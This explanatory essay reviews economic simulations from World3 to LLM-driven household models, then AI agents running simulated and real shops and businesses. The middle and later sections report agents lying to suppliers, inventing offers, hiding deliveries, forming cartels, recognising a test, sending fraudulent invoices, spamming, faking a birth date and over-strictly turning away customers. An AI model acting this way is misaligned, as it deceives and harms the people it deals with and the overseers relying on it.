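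World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), tracked worldwide totals for population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, with feedback between them. It did not represent individual people, firms or countries. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues built it at MIT using Jay Forrester's system dynamics. In the model, industrial growth uses up resources, and extracting what remains takes a growing share of industrial output. In the standard scenario, growth continued into the 21st century, and then industry, food and population declined steeply. The team presented this as a pattern of behaviour that would follow from existing policies, not as a forecast of specific dates.

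Later researchers compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard scenario well. In 2021, Gaya Herrington used newer data and found that two other scenarios matched most closely. One assumes twice the resources and still ends in collapse, while the other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

These checks show that World3 got several broad trends about right for decades, which is impressive for a model of its age. They provide much less evidence about the collapse, because the scenarios differ little until around 2020. To see why, suppose a resource would last 250 years at the current rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. The resource would run out in a little over 70 years, and twice as much would last a little over 90. Annual use is identical in the two cases until the smaller stock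 begins to run short, so decades of accurate data on use can't show how large the stock is.

Economists also complained that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people recycle it or switch to something else. The model allowed for some technological change, but its designers had to specify how much.

The Living Earth Simulator was much more ambitious. The physicist Dirk Helbing and a large group of European researchers proposed it around 2010 as part of a project called FuturICT. It would have combined models of economies, epidemics, conflict and the environment, updated by a "planetary nervous system" of sensors and online data. FuturICT competed for a European Union grant of up to €1 billion over ten years. In 2013 the EU chose projects on graphene and the human brain instead, so nobody built the simulator.

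### An agent for every person in Austria

An agent-based model represents people and firms individually and calculates national totals by adding up what they do. In a typical model, firms begin each simulated quarter by estimating how much they will sell. They hire workers, buy materials and, if necessary, ask a bank for credit. Households receive wages or benefits and go shopping, but a shop may run out of what they want. Every payment reduces one agent's money and increases another's. The next quarter starts from these results. Because some of the matching between buyers and sellers is random, researchers run the model many times and average the results.

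Representing firms separately matters when they differ. Suppose ten firms have an average of €10,000, and a bad month costs each €6,000. A model with one average firm predicts that they all survive. But if five firms have €18,000 and five have €2,000, the poorer five can't pay their bills. Their workers then spend less, and their suppliers lose customers.

For a long time, agent-based models of whole economies could produce realistic-looking booms and slumps but couldn't compete at forecasting. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues presented one that could in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023). Their model of Austria represents all the country's people and firms and uses official data, including a census, business records and input-output tables. Its agents follow simple rules, such as predicting growth and inflation by extrapolating from recent figures.

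Poledna and colleagues tested the agent-based model on periods whose data they had not used to set it up. It was competitive with two standard methods. One projects a few national totals from their past values, and the other derives such totals from the choices of idealised households and firms that plan ahead.

Representing every Austrian with an agent therefore didn't make national forecasts dramatically better. The detail was useful for other purposes, such as forecasting individual industries and estimating the effects of the 2020 lockdown. But accurate national totals don't show that the model is right about any particular firm or family.

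### The 500-million-household simulation

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used trained AI models instead of simple rules to make decisions for simulated households. The researchers built 500 million synthetic household records from survey data, each with 36 fields such as age, income, spending, assets and debt. A small model called YN-mini, with 421 million parameters, reads a household's description and chooses from a list of options. A separate program then calculates how the choice changes the household's cash and debt.

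YN-mini learned from 2.93 million examples and correctly predicted 74.55% of 240,458 answers from people outside its training data. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 71.77% of the time, so YN-mini gets only about 28 more answers right per 1,000. The questions cover people's attitudes, financial knowledge and personal characteristics as well as their financial choices.

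The household descriptions helped: on a sample of 20,000 answers, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.2% when Li and colleagues removed them, and to 69.6% when they substituted someone else's. On another sample, YN-mini scored 74.7% and GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general model, scored 69.3%, though Astra had not been trained for this survey and had little time to reason.

The largest experiment used 12 million of the 500 million households. For each household, YN-mini chose whether to put off a large purchase, borrow half the price, or borrow all of it. It made this choice once for a purchase of 20,000 yuan and once for one of 30,000 yuan, with a matching credit limit each time. The loans lasted 24 months, but the simulation followed the households' finances for only 12. The experiment took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. At that speed, the earlier example of 100 decisions a day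 for everyone alive would need only about 80,000 such processors, although each decision would be a simple choice from a list.

With the larger purchase and credit limit, average household spending over the year rose by 2,887 yuan, average year-end debt rose by 2,072 yuan, and the share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not compare these results with real purchases or defaults, and some look implausible. For example, all 2,364,307 households with a decision-maker aged 65 or over put off both purchases. The researchers say this behaviour needs testing against real demand before anyone uses the results by age in a forecast.

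The language of the questions also strongly affected the results. In a smaller test based on 207 records, raising the purchase price and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The 12-million-household experiment used English.

### One check against real spending

In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared forecasts with what 1,060 urban Chinese households actually spent in 2018, when the government cut income tax. Two-thirds of each forecast came from the household's earlier spending, and a simulation supplied the last four months. The researchers compared their AI models with a calculation of what a perfectly rational household would do, and with the simple assumption that each household would spend as much as before.

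| Method | Average error (yuan) | Forecast of average spending (yuan) | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spending as before | 52,421 | Not reported | None |
| Perfectly rational household | 53,128 | 92,840 | +250 |
| YN-master-9B, a larger trained model | 51,312 | 79,746 | −904 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | 116,041 | −2,006 |

Actual spending averaged 99,301 yuan. The larger model had the smallest average error, but it was only 2% smaller than the error from assuming no change, and the model underestimated average spending by a fifth. YN-mini, which had made the choices for the 12 million households, had an error 38% larger than assuming no change. The researchers could not rule out that data on these households had been used to develop the models.

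The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to choose policies with such a model. The tax cut gave the average household 221 yuan over the period. The larger model forecast individual spending best, yet in its simulation households responded to the tax cut by spending 904 yuan less. Nobody can observe what the same families would have spent without the tax cut, so the data can't directly disprove this result, but it is implausible. A family might save all of a small windfall, but it would need an unusual reason to cut its spending by four times that amount.

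### A simulated vending machine

Managing part of an economy involves ordering goods, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, as well as making predictions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests AI agents on a small version of this job. Each agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock into the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its account balance at the end.

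| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in November 2025 | About $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026 | $15,515 |
| A strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 |

The best score nearly tripled in less than a year. The human figure of $63,000, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* attributes to Andon Labs, is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a person's score on the test. If it is right, the leading model earned about a quarter of what was possible. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the human figure. Linear projections are unreliable over such a long period, though, and one good release could shorten the wait considerably.

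A stronger model doesn't always run a vending machine better. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a test of this task, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible test question. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. But it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

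Fable 5.2 also recalled that the simulation gives each product a price elasticity, a reference price and a basic level of sales. These three numbers, adjusted for things like weather and season, therefore describe much of what an agent needs to know about its customers.

Suppose the agent buys cans of soda for $1 and sells ten a day at $2. Each 20-cent price increase reduces sales by 1.5 cans a day. Its daily profit is $10 at $2, $10.20 at $2.20 and $9.80 at $2.40, so even perfect pricing adds very little. Persuading the supplier to accept 60 cents a can would raise the daily profit at the original price to $14. This fits Andon Labs' observation that the best models are good at getting cheap supplies, either by negotiating persistently or by finding a better supplier. The best models also work steadily all year, whereas weaker models lose track of the task.

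### Lies, cartels and price wars

Some models get low prices by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a competing offer that Opus had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score doesn't require misconduct.

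These tactics might work less well outside the simulation, where suppliers can check invoices, sue or warn each other. A model that learned from the simulation that lying works might be wrong about real suppliers.

A competitive version of the test puts several agents' machines in the same place. GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less there on average than when it ran a machine alone, Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 earned 12% less. Rivals can undercut an agent's prices, so it has to predict how they will react as well as what customers will buy. An agent can avoid some of this difficulty by making a deal with its competitors. The earlier Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

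### Real shops

Real customers have given AI shopkeepers much more trouble. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. According to Anthropic, it lost money, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

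The second phase used newer models and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop became profitable. But the chief executive often approved generous treatment of customers. Simple procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, seem to have helped more.

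Customers still found ways to exploit such systems. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, reporters manipulated an AI-run vending kiosk into giving away its stock. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000, also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A model that assumes customers only want to buy things will mispredict the behaviour of those who enjoy making it fail.

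By August 2025, seven office vending machines run by AI agents had sold more than $14,000 of goods, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). But most of their customers worked at AI companies or related firms, where an AI shopkeeper is itself an attraction, so a shop open to the public is a harder test. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report from September, describes a store that had no customers, stocked nothing useful and was losing money fast.

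### Starting a business from nothing

In the vending simulation, customers turn up even if the agent does nothing to find them. Several tests in 2026 removed that advantage. Bottleneck Labs, a research company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made legitimate improvements to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, with no new revenue.

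The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and the company immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

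The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had three of the strongest current models invent and run five businesses each. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a way to take payments, and they sold things like translations and calls from Santa. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results published on 5 December.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
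|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it did the least. It spent little on advertising and interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 found real demand, such as for same-day funeral programmes, but spent too much on advertising. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If a click costs $2, Fable 5.2 would pay about $118 in advertising for a sale that brought in $63 on average, while a typical business would pay $50 in advertising per sale.

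Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money. The rules also banned unsolicited messages, which may have made customers harder to reach. Even so, Fable 5.2's sales are a clear improvement on the September test, in which seven models earned nothing. The agents could already build websites and handle orders. Their main weakness was not knowing what strangers would pay for or how to reach them cheaply.

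### The missing links

No system described here both models resource flows as a connected whole and convincingly explains how individual people decide. In the Hong Kong simulation, the larger purchase and credit limit led 12 million households to spend about 35 billion yuan more, but no shop received the money, and the spending did not affect prices, factory hiring or household incomes.

Including those effects could greatly change the answer. If shops and factories had spare capacity, and 60% of each extra yuan they received led to further spending, total spending would rise by about 87 billion yuan (35 ÷ 0.4). If they had no spare capacity, prices might rise until households were buying no more goods than before.

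The Austrian model does include this circulation of money, because one agent's spending is another's income. An obvious next step would be to put trained household models inside a similar framework, but errors in the households' behaviour would then spread. If simulated families wrongly cut their spending after a tax cut, simulated shops would lay off workers, who would also spend less. The household models would therefore first need to become much better at what-if questions.

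The Hong Kong model also started from less precise data than Cybersyn, whose factories reported their actual stocks, though not always promptly. The Hong Kong team had only broad categories for many of its figures and had to fill in the details. For example, it assumed that every household held 39.1% of its financial assets as cash, and it gave households of unknown income 72,000 yuan a year. Such assumptions are reasonable for an experiment, but they could badly mislead someone trying to identify which families would run out of money in a given month.

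Most of these models also track money rather than physical goods. A payment of 500 yuan for rice doesn't show how much rice there is, where it is stored or whether a lorry is available to move it. World3 tracked physical resources, but only as totals for the world, so it could not be used to locate particular goods either.

Even an agent that knew where everything was would need people or machines to move it. Andon Labs' staff restock its office machines for a fee when an agent asks them to. According to Faisal, Astra asked for human help 21 times in the December test and would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up and continued.
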